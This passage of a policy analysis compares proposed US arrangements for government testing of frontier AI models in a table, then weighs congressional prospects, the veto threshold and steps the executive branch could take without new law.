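| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who grants access | Who may publish | Who decides what follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDC assessors under the executive order | Defense Department | Defense Department | The developer | Defense Department | The NSA on designation, the developer on release |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Energy Department, with no funding named | Energy secretary | The law requires it | Nobody has a stated right | The developer, until Congress acts |
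| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The law names the NSA | The law requires it | Probably the NSA | The NSA, within its deadline |
| CAISSI with more money and legal protection | Congress, through Commerce | The law would name CAISSI | The developer, unless a law requires it | CAISSI, if the law says so | The developer, or the commerce secretary in an emergency |
| Illinois audits | The developer | The developer | The law requires it | The law sets publication rules | The developer, then perhaps a court |
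| White House accord | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer's board |
| Two laboratories, as for warheads | Energy Department | Energy Department | The developer, unless a law requires it | Energy Department, but Congress gets both reports | The developer |

Congress could combine several of the arrangements in the table, for example by using the Hawley and Blumenthal bill's access rules with a second laboratory and a legal duty to publish summaries. The new Congress may be more willing to try. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and one of the FRONTIER Act's authors is already reworking it to add audit requirements.

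President Trump is the main obstacle. He said in September that existing powers were enough, which Reuters read as suggesting that he wouldn't sign new AI rules. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and perhaps 31 Republican representatives.

Some of the changes don't need Congress. The Defense Department could use an existing contract to have an FFRDC review the NSA's benchmark. The energy secretary could have a second laboratory repeat a test and promise to forward both reports unchanged. A later secretary could drop either practice just as easily, and both would still depend on developers' willingness to share their models.
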